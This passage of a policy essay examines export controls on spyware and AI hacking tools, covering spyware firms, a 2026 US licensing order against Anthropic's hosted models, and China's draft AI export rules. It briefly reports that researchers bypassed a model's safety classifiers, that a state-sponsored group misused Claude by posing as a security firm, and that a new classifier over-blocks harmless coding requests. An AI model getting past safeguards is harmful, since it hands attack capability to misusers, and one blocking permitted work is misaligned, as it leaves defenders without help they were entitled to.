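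The exemption for published material would also let her post everything online without a licence, even if the router company had not yet fixed the flaw. That would be far more dangerous than sending the attack tool to one Chinese agency.

### Hacking Team and FinFisher

Hacking Team sold its spyware, Remote Control System, to police and intelligence agencies. In 2015 an intruder stole and published the company's internal files. The following year the Italian government withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence, so the company needed separate approval for each sale outside the European Union. It was later sold and now operates as Memento Labs. The leak had already embarrassed the company and its customers, so it is unclear how much the loss of the licence contributed to its decline.

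The files also showed how it reached foreign buyers. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025), a study of the spyware market for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, traces sales from as early as 2012 to government agencies in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Turkmenistan through another Italian company, RCS Lab. RCS Lab later made its own spyware.

Prosecutors in Munich investigated FinFisher for selling surveillance software to Turkey without an export licence. Its German companies filed for insolvency in early 2022, and the next year the prosecutors charged four former managers. This is probably the clearest case of export law helping to close a spyware maker. Enforcement worked because the company had its offices, bank accounts and managers in Germany, the same country whose export licence it allegedly lacked.

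### NSO Group

NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes the spyware Pegasus, which can infect a phone without the owner clicking on anything. Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but has its own export licensing system. According to the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, the Israeli defence ministry closely supervised NSO's sales. Governments that used Pegasus against journalists and dissidents therefore did not have to evade export controls to get it. Israel could have refused to license those sales but may not have wanted to.

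The United States responded in November 2021, when BIS put NSO and another Israeli spyware maker, Candiru, on its Entity List (BIS, *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List*, 2021). American companies need a licence to supply a listed firm with anything covered by the export regulations. The listing filled a gap in the ordinary rules, because the ACE licence exception excludes Israeli government buyers but not private Israeli companies as such.

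Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that the listing had significantly damaged NSO's finances and made the company something of an outcast in business. American officials said at the time that they would neither lift the listing nor rescind an executive order that effectively prevents US agencies from buying Pegasus. NSO's spending also suggests that the listing was costly. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Will NSO’s US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?*, found that NSO had paid lobbyists at least $7.6 million between 2020 and 2024, much of it to try to get the restrictions lifted.

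In October 2025 NSO confirmed that a group of American investors had bought control of it. A month later it named David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel and friend of President Trump, as its chairman. He has promised to recruit American police forces as customers. NSO was still on the Entity List in June 2026, according to Meta's *Fighting Spyware* (2026).

In 2019 NSO's software compromised about 1,400 accounts in 20 countries on WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, and WhatsApp sued NSO in California. A jury awarded WhatsApp $167 million in punitive damages in May 2025. Kovacs (2025), in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*, reports that Judge Phyllis Hamilton found this sum excessive but ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp's users. NSO has appealed against the order.

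In June 2026 Meta accused NSO of breaking the court order. Mint's *WhatsApp accuses Israeli spyware NSO Group's Pegasus of targeting users again* reports that fewer than 10 people, most of them in Jordan and Lebanon, had received malicious links. Meta asked Judge Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, and in October she refused. According to Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, WhatsApp relied on evidence from a single Meta engineer, who had found 23 new accounts with technical traits that Meta associated with NSO. WhatsApp withheld details of how he had found them because spyware makers could use that information to avoid detection. Hamilton ruled that the evidence was not clear and convincing.

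Apple dropped its case against NSO in 2024 because it feared exposing security information. Companies that host AI models could face the same difficulty, since they may have to reveal the signals they use to identify a banned customer in order to prove in court that the customer has returned.

### Intellexa

Intellexa, a group of linked companies that sells the Predator spyware, was harder to regulate than NSO. Its founder, the former Israeli intelligence officer Tal Dilian, set it up in Cyprus and then moved to Greece, which put it outside the Israeli licensing system that supervised NSO. BIS added Intellexa to the Entity List in July 2023.

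In 2024 the US Treasury went further and sanctioned seven people tied to the group, as well as several companies. The Entity List only restricts what American firms may supply, whereas Treasury sanctions freeze any property that those named hold in the United States and forbid Americans to do almost any business with them. Foreign banks often avoid them too.

Vögele (2025), an analyst at the security company Recorded Future, saw Intellexa still operating in several countries, including Iraq, after it changed its technical infrastructure. Google's threat researchers also found that it had adapted, evaded the restrictions and kept selling, according to the Greek news site Dnews.

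On 30 December 2025, the Treasury lifted the sanctions on three of the seven people, Sara Hamou, Andrea Gambazzi and Merom Harpaz, but kept them on Dilian. Newsmax's *Trump Administration Removes Spyware-linked Execs From Sanctions List* (2025) reports that an American official said each of the three had shown steps to separate from Intellexa. If so, the sanctions had deprived the group of a top executive, a manager and a distributor, which is about as much as personal sanctions can be expected to achieve. But the Treasury published no evidence. MeriTalk's *Treasury Removes Sanctions on Spyware-Linked Executives* quotes John Scott-Railton, who investigates spyware at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, asking whether the three had fully stepped away, and when.

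Two months later a Greek court convicted Dilian, Hamou and two other people over the use of Predator against people in Greece. The Straits Times' *Intellexa founder says he plans to appeal Greek court ruling* reports that the offences were misdemeanours and that the court suspended the prison sentences pending appeal. Meta calls the verdict the first criminal conviction of spyware executives anywhere. In July 2026 eight victims sued Intellexa and people they link to it for €1 million each, according to The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026).

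The Greek case relied on ordinary privacy and personal data laws, not export law. The court had victims and a local company within reach, but it tried Dilian in his absence. If he loses his appeal and does not return, Greece will need another country's help to imprison him.

### Did the controls only move the trade?

Critics can point to a long record of evasion. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026), another report in the Atlantic Council series, describes how spyware makers use resellers to reach buyers they could not sell to directly. The Israeli company Quadream set up its own reseller in 2017 to promote its products outside Israel and get around export controls. In 2021 an Intellexa company sold surveillance technology to a Swiss firm operating from the British Virgin Islands, and the technology ended up with the government of Bangladesh. In Mexico, ten resellers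 handled sales of Pegasus to government agencies, and some of their contracts disguised both the product and its maker.

The overall market also seems to have grown. The first edition of the study, *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Roberts, Herr and colleagues, 2024), counted 435 entities in 42 countries, including spyware makers, their suppliers, their investors and prominent individuals. Graham and colleagues, with data up to 2024, raised the total to 561 in 46 countries. They found that companies were still changing their names and moving between jurisdictions much as they had before the sanctions.

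The 29% increase in a year is in the number of entities listed, not in sales. Of the 130 entities that the second edition added, only 43 were new in 2024. The other 87 were older, and the researchers had either missed them the first time or only now connected them to the trade. Only four of the 130 were spyware vendors, while 55 were individuals and 34 were investors. The data show that sanctions did not make the market disappear, but they cannot show whether it is larger or smaller than it would have been without them.

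The number of American investors in the sample rose from 11 to 31 in 2024, making the United States the largest source of investors. In early 2025 an American company, Integrity Partners, invested in Candiru, which had been on the Entity List for more than three years. Graham and colleagues call this an enforcement gap. The Entity List restricts exports to a company but does not by itself prohibit buying a stake in it.

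Other evidence suggests that pressure on individual firms hurt them. NSO lost money and has spent years trying to get off the list, and FinFisher closed. Dark Reading's *Commercial Spyware Use Roars Back Despite Sanctions* takes a middle view, that the American measures worked for a time before sanctioned sellers returned. That seems about right for Intellexa, which had already arranged its business so that no single government supervised it. NSO, however, wants American customers and suppliers, so it has a lot to gain from satisfying the US government.

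Export controls did more than move the spyware trade elsewhere. Measures against named companies and people hurt the trade most, while the Wassenaar entries mainly gave governments a legal basis for prosecuting exporters at home or refusing them licences. Listing the technology stopped very little where a government was willing to approve the sales, as Israel was with many of NSO's.

A company that sells autonomous hacking tools to governments would face the same pressure, since it too would need investors, suppliers and a good reputation. But AI may make such companies easier to replace. Spyware usually needs a chain of exploits, each getting past a different layer of a phone's defences, and Roberts and colleagues found that vendors often buy the exploits they lack from specialist brokers. If a model can find the flaws and write the exploits, a new vendor will need fewer specialists and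 brokers, and closing down an old one will disrupt the trade for less time. Criminals who run a free agent framework with an open-weight model have no company for BIS to list.

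## Licensing access to hosted models: the US order against Anthropic

The US government can enforce its rules far more easily against a company that runs its models on its own servers in the United States than against a spyware maker that keeps changing countries. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to control who could use two of Anthropic's hosted models. Anthropic complied within hours, but could do so only by cutting off all users, including the NSA.

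### From a voluntary scheme to a licence requirement

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It invited AI developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days. The NSA and two other agencies were to design a classified test to decide which models the scheme covered. Officials and developers would choose "trusted partners", organisations that could use a new model before the public.

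The scheme was voluntary. The order expressly disclaims any power to require a licence or prior approval for an AI model, according to *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird.

A week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards that included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Because both versions are the same model underneath, anyone who got completely past Fable 5's safeguards would have the hacking abilities Anthropic had reserved for Glasswing.

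Researchers at Amazon then reported a way to bypass some of those safeguards, and the government learned of it. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter forbade the company to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

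Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June a second letter dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* puts the number of organisations at around 100. Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

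Anthropic had made concessions by then. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it announced a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised to let government testers examine major new models and their safeguards before release, tell officials quickly about serious ways around the safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. It is unclear how far the government could hold the company to these commitments. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) points out that the letter of 26 June refers to a commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases" but does not elaborate.

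### The legal basis

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, and BIS does not have to publish a draft rule or invite comments. These letters usually have narrow targets. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes how the department has regularly used them to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China.

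The letter cited two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the regulations, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

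The first provision was a poor match for the order, which required a licence for every foreigner, whether a Russian military hacker or a security engineer at a British hospital. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it finds no precedent for turning that worry into a worldwide licence requirement that ignores the user's country and purpose.

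Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the second provision's interagency and public notice process, set out in section 4817, before treating the models as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He said that "is informed" letters do not need the sign-off from other departments that ordinary licence applications do, but that sign-off is separate from the section 4817 process the members had asked about.

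### Is using a model an export?

An export control requires an export, but the weights of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 never left the servers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three things the department might have treated as the export: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself. If BIS controls them, Anthropic needs a licence to send them abroad and, under the deemed-export rule, to give them to a foreign engineer in California. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would not affect public access. It would shut out some of Anthropic's own researchers, perhaps including people needed to repair the safeguards.

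The government had tried to control weights before. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Exports to the first needed no licence, exports to the second would probably be approved, and exports to the third, which included China, would probably be refused. The rule exempted open-weight models, as Reddie notes, and so applied only to weights that their owners were already trying to keep secret. It could restrict a company from moving its closed model to a data centre abroad, but not from releasing the weights publicly.

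In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply in full, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), BIS had not formally rescinded it by mid-2026 but was not enforcing it. Even if enforced, a rule about weights would not have stopped a foreign customer from using Fable 5 on an American server.

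The model's answers are a more promising basis for the order. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and the control list includes know-how for developing intrusion software. If a model explained to a customer in Moscow how to build a new attack, that explanation might count as controlled technology. This could justify a control on dangerous answers, but hardly on every answer, because most have nothing to do with hacking. Lutnick's letter also named the models rather than their answers, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out.

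That leaves access, which the letter tried to control. The deemed-export rule applies only if there is a "release" of technology or source code. The Harvard essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 and reads the reply does not see its weights or code.

BIS had also given companies three advisory opinions about remote computing, and all three supported the opposite view. The first (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009) concluded that the regulations do not cover renting out computing capacity over the internet, as long as the provider does not send the customer any controlled software or technology. If customers use the rented machines to send something abroad, the customers are the exporters, not the provider. A 2011 opinion applied the same reasoning to deemed exports.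 According to Burns (2013), it held that a cloud provider could employ foreign IT staff without difficulty because the provider was not an exporter.

The third opinion covered the situation most like Fable 5's. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) considered online stores whose customers use a full-featured program in the cloud without ever downloading it. DeButts (2014), a lawyer, read this opinion, together with the earlier two, as meaning that companies could provide software this way to people abroad without an export licence. Mayer Brown reports that the three opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026 and that companies throughout the industry relied on them.

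The department's best answer is probably distillation, which means putting a huge number of questions to one model and training another on the replies. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, copied some of its models' abilities this way. If a customer can reproduce much of a model by using it, using it starts to look like receiving it. The Harvard essay counters that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though a skilled programmer can laboriously recover source code from it. And because distillation takes so many questions, it is a better argument for limiting bulk use than for stopping a foreign student from asking a single question.

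The department probably lacked the power it claimed over ordinary remote use. The House seems to have had doubts too, since in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS such a power.

### Why one letter was enough, and why it hit everyone

Legal doubts aside, the order was very easy to enforce, whereas years of sanctions had not shut down Intellexa. The department only had to write to one company, which had offices, staff and a great deal of money in the United States and could turn off the models itself. It did not have to find anyone or ask another government for help.

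The order was hard to apply because it depended on nationality. Suppose two engineers share an office in Ohio and use Fable 5 through their employer's account. One is a Canadian on a work visa, and the other is a German with a green card, which makes her a lawful permanent resident. The order barred the Canadian but not the German. Their requests come from the same building over the same connection, and nothing in them shows either engineer's immigration status.

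To protect its users' privacy, Anthropic did not collect their nationality. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka observes that the order would have affected far fewer people if Anthropic had had this information. But many firms build products on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic may never deal with the people who use those products. Each of those firms would also have needed to check its own users' nationality.

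Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. This could allow a future order to be more selective. But a nationality check would mostly burden honest foreigners, because the people the government most wants to exclude are the most likely to lie or borrow an American's account. The state-sponsored group that misused Claude in 2025 had already passed itself off as a security company.

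Approving organisations by name worked better. Officials and Anthropic could check about 100 of them in two weeks, and each one could answer for its own employees. This approach suits a restricted model such as Mythos 5, but it would be unworkable for a public product such as Fable 5, which Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

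### What defenders lost

The organisations in Project Glasswing, which included the NSA and defenders in allied countries, lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. The approvals of 26 June went to American organisations, and four days later Anthropic was still working with the government to readmit other partners in the US and abroad.

Ordinary companies lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days, roughly a tenth of the head start that the capability lag gives defenders. But they still had other strong models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

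Some of the harm continued after the order ended. Anthropic acknowledges that its new classifier more often blocks harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and passes them to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. In July Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, complained that oversensitive safeguards were stopping defenders while foreign rivals continued their work.

### The case against the order and the case for it

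Security specialists objected within two days. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, led an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. More than 40 people had signed it by that Sunday evening, and the number later passed 100. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that the signatories argued models of this class were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They named other American models and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, as having similar abilities.

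Moussouris signed the letter and had read the Amazon report, which Anthropic had shown her privately. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the reported behaviour was ordinary defensive work, and that no one could remove it without making the model worse at defence. She had served on the American expert group that spent years renegotiating the Wassenaar entries on intrusion software, and she saw the same mistake in both cases, a broad control that held up defenders without slowing attackers.

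Anthropic's own tests support the critics. The company found that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had identified in the Amazon report. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, several of which are on sale to anyone, so others with the report could repeat the test. If the result is right, anyone who wanted this ability could switch to another model, and the order prevented almost no misuse of it.

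Lutnick wrote in his letter that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the administration issued the order reluctantly, and only after Anthropic had refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risks and not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, which The Wall Street Journal had reported.

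The government's argument has some force even if the first bypass was minor. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's abilities, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a general way past them. A bypass three days after release could reasonably have alarmed officials who thought a worse one might follow. That concern supports withdrawing Fable 5 until its safeguards improved, but it does little to justify taking Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, whose access had never depended on those safeguards.

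It also doesn't explain why the government singled out Anthropic. Rozenshtein noted reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Some observers suspected a political motive, because the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in February after a dispute over military uses of its models. A California judge called the designation unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, but a divided appeals court in Washington later sided with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

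### A lawsuit without a ruling, and review under threat

Anthropic did not challenge the export order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company that employs developers in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It called the harm from losing Fable 5 "immediate, irreparable and existential" (Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). The company argued that the order exceeded the department's powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It also relied on a limit in American sanctions law that protects "informational materials" from government control.

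The government withdrew the order a week later, and Legion dropped its claims (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). Much as in Bernstein's encryption case, the rule changed before the courts had settled whether it was lawful. Whether remote use of a model can be an export therefore remains unsettled in American law.

Meanwhile, the voluntary scheme of 2 June had become harder to refuse. On 26 June OpenAI announced that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Mayer Brown reports that the company did this at the government's request. OpenAI called it a short-term step and said it did not want such reviews to become the norm for releasing models. The government had not yet published the scheme's procedures or definitions.

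In July a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's path. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies, without public rules that apply to everyone.

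Taking part in a review does not protect a developer either. Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards with the American government and AISI before release, but it still received the letter three days after release. A company in that position might well win in court by arguing that remote use is not an export, but its product could be offline for months before a judge agreed. Anthropic negotiated instead and had its models back online in 18 days.

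## China's draft export controls on AI hacking technology

China's draft export controls, proposed in October 2026, would let foreigners keep using the most capable Chinese models over the internet, but developers would need a licence to send those models' weights abroad. The draft would also ban the export of some AI hacking technology outright. The United States had taken the opposite approach in June 2026, when it treated foreigners' use of a hosted model as an export.

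The proposal matters outside China because most of the country's leading AI companies publish their models' weights, and the attackers running ARTEX mostly chose Chinese models. Few governments are in a better position to slow the supply of substitute models.

### What is a draft and what already applies

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48. It would add 40 technologies in AI, solar power and biomedicine to a catalogue that China has kept since 2001. The catalogue bans the export of some technologies and requires a licence to export others. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, counts six bans and 17 licence requirements among the 23 AI entries.

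All of these entries are still proposals. Comments closed on 15 November, and no final version appears to have followed by early December.

A duty to register exports, however, took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. It applies to anyone who transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or lets a foreign owner take control of it. The Commerce Ministry can add further cases. Exporters must report who will receive the technology, where it is going, what it is for and roughly what it is worth, according to etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). They decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The duty also covers exports already under way.

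Registration is a filing that needs no approval (National Law Review, 2026), so it does not by itself stop exports. But it lets officials see what is leaving the country before they settle the final rules. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found no earlier revision of the catalogue that included a registration requirement.

It is less clear whether a developer has to register before publishing weights for free. An open licence allows people abroad to use the technology, and ChinaTalk notes that the form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases. But the law firm Akin describes the scope of the duty as unsettled in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

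The rule on foreign owners would make it harder for companies to escape the controls by moving abroad. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, had relocated to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. ChinaTalk expects that a similar sale would need an export licence under the new entries, wherever the company has its headquarters. Intellexa avoided Israel's licensing system by setting up elsewhere, but a Chinese company with staff or founders still in China would find it difficult to do the same.

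### The entries on hacking

The ban covers AI technology that generates malicious code, adapts it to get past defences and automatically changes it to avoid detection. Antivirus programs recognise much malicious software by patterns in its code, so repeatedly rewriting the code without changing what it does can make those patterns useless. According to Akin, the ban applies to technology that meets set performance thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The second condition may exclude little, because code that can break into a well-defended company can often also break into a power station.

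AI-assisted vulnerability discovery (finding flaws in software) would need an export licence if it meets set benchmarks. Jincheng Tongda & Neal attribute this milder treatment to its usefulness in defence as well as attack. The draft therefore treats finding a flaw differently from producing malicious code, on the assumption that only the first has enough legitimate uses to justify exports. Penetration testers would disagree, because they also need to test whether a client's defences can catch malicious code that changes.

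Other entries cover AI agents. China would ban exports of high-performance agents made mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. It would require licences for technology that lets agents plan tasks, use tools and work together, again above set levels of performance. Agent frameworks perform these functions. Unlike the Wassenaar entries, these entries could cover a general-purpose coding assistant, because they depend on its performance rather than whether its maker intended it for hacking.

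The Commerce Ministry also said that products made with listed technologies are not controlled. This exemption is easy to apply to solar panels, which a customer can buy without learning how to make them, but much harder to apply to a hacking tool, because the product and the technology may be the same file.

### Three tests for large models

A separate entry would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, source code and architecture. The entry would cover a model if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top 10.

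The first number comes from a 2023 executive order by US President Biden and was used again in the AI Diffusion Rule. No released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk. It cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put the largest at about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the threshold.

Chinese developers are short of computing power, and many use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on each token. A common rule of thumb for the computing involved is

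*training operations ≈ 6 × parameters active at a time × tokens of training text.*

As its name indicates, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses about 95 billion of them for each token. By this formula, it would reach 10²⁶ operations after training on about 175 trillion tokens, compared with about 7 trillion for a model that used all 2.4 trillion parameters for every token.

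The test on total parameters covers such models. ChinaTalk lists four that exceed 2 trillion: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai had models of around 1 trillion or more, but none above 2 trillion. A developer could stay below the limit with a model of 1.9 trillion parameters and would probably lose little by doing so today, but it will lose more if models keep growing. Alibaba announced plans in September for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

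The top-10 test is the hardest to design around. It relies on public evaluations by "mainstream" testing organisations and large platforms, but the draft names no particular ranking. A model could qualify by ranking high for overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or even number of uses. A small, cheap model could therefore qualify because many people use it, as could a model of any size that leads a hacking benchmark.

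Developers can avoid the control through timing, though, because the test uses the model's rank at the time of export. Public rankings usually appear after a release. A developer that publishes its weights on launch day may have no rank yet, while one that first offers the model as a hosted service and publishes the weights a month later may by then be in the top 10. The test could therefore penalise the more cautious developer. A developer could also wait for its model's rank to fall, since a model that ranks eighth in October may rank fifteenth by spring. Unlike the 40-bit limit on encryption keys, this threshold moves automatically as the technology improves.

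A model below all three limits could still face export restrictions. China would ban exports of models trained on its "core data" and provided as services, and require licences for those trained on "important data". The country's internet regulator defines important data broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. A model with at most 0.1% important data is exempt from this licence requirement if it also meets several other conditions, such as not reproducing the data in its answers.

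### Using a model and receiving it

ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints in full the Commerce Ministry's answers to questions about the draft. The ministry counts a transfer as an export if it moves restricted technology from inside China to somewhere outside it. The table shows how this rule applies to a model that meets one of the three tests and whose weights are still secret.

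| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through a website, an app or an API (a connection for other programs) | No licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on customers' own devices | No licence, but "lightweight" has no definition |
| Installs the model on its own servers abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Gives the weights to one foreign customer | Licence |
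| Publishes the weights for everyone | Licence, with automatic approval proposed |

The first row gives Chinese companies a clear answer that American companies lack, but it also leaves a large gap for hacking. A criminal abroad could rent a Chinese model by the hour and connect it to an agent framework, and the developer would not need an export licence. These export rules also would not require the developer to monitor the criminal's requests or close his account.

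The ministry's answer concerned restricted large models, so it does not settle whether a Chinese company could sell malicious code generation as an online service. Such a service would probably not be an export under the ministry's test, because the customer would receive malicious code but not the technology that produced it. If so, the ban would stop a company from selling the technology abroad but not the code it generates.

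A developer that offers its model as a service may still need an export licence, as National Law Review points out. Z.ai, for example, already offers models through Amazon Web Services. If it built a model above one of the thresholds and put the unpublished weights on Amazon's servers abroad, it would be exporting them, even if customers could only send questions to the model. Z.ai might not get automatic approval either, because the ministry offered that for a developer's own cloud.

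### Does the public-domain exemption empty the entries?

The AI entries, including the ban on malicious-code technology, do not apply to technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, so published weights and frameworks could still circulate freely. The exemption leaves much of what attackers use now outside the controls, and ChinaTalk notes that it gives developers a reason to rush to release large models before the rules become final.

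National Law Review observes that technology is not "already public" until someone publishes it, so a developer must deal with the export rules before first publishing it. The outcome depends on whether the technology is restricted or prohibited.

Suppose a company in Hangzhou builds an AI system that finds software flaws and meets the benchmarks. The company would need a licence to sell it to a bank in Singapore. It would also need one to post the system publicly online, but the ministry proposes to grant that licence automatically, so the company could post the system almost as soon as it files. The bank could then download it for free. American export rules have much the same result, although an American publisher usually does not have to notify the government first.

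If the company builds a system that meets the thresholds for malicious code, publishing it would break the ban, because automatic approval is not available for prohibited technology. Control before release could have the most effect here, since a company with offices and staff in China has much more to lose than an anonymous programmer. Once an anonymous programmer posts such a system, the exemption seems to cover every later copy, because it applies to public technology whether or not anyone had permission to publish it. He could also avoid the ban by combining a published model with a framework he writes himself, as long as the result stays below the thresholds or nobody traces it to him.

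The entries could matter much more for large models than for frameworks, because few companies in China can train a large model. As described so far, automatic approval would give the government advance notice of each release but barely delay it, though the ministry has not yet defined who qualifies or how the procedure would work. If officials instead took three months to review each release, the capability lag of 4 to 7 months would grow to about 7 to 10, at least until developers in other countries filled the gap.

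Defenders could lose more from the licence requirement on finding flaws. The ministry's examples of exports that would get automatic approval include joint research using foreign resources and work on international standards, but not reporting a flaw to the foreign company that can fix it. The Wassenaar countries had to add an exemption for such reports in 2017. Companies that rely on Chinese models also face uncertainty. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) warns that Indian businesses may not know which future releases they will be able to use.

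### Safety, trade secrets or leverage

The Commerce Ministry cited safety as its reason, warning that non-state actors could use AI that writes and alters malicious code to attack critical infrastructure and government systems. It also called the revision routine, said it did not target any country, and pointed out that other major economies control similar technologies.

Outside analysts mostly see a larger purpose in the draft. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that the choice of AI, solar power and biotechnology, where China has a growing lead, went beyond routine maintenance. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia saw the draft as a response to Western sovereignty requirements on AI and other technologies, according to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). A Hong Kong commentary, HK01's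 *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), approvingly describes the list as a way to protect national assets and gain bargaining chips against Washington.

Chinese state media also complain about companies leaving. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* says American investment rules have led some funds to demand that Chinese companies relocate. It cites an AI video company that closed its Shenzhen business and moved its whole team and technology to the United States. The registration rule on foreign owners closely matches this concern.

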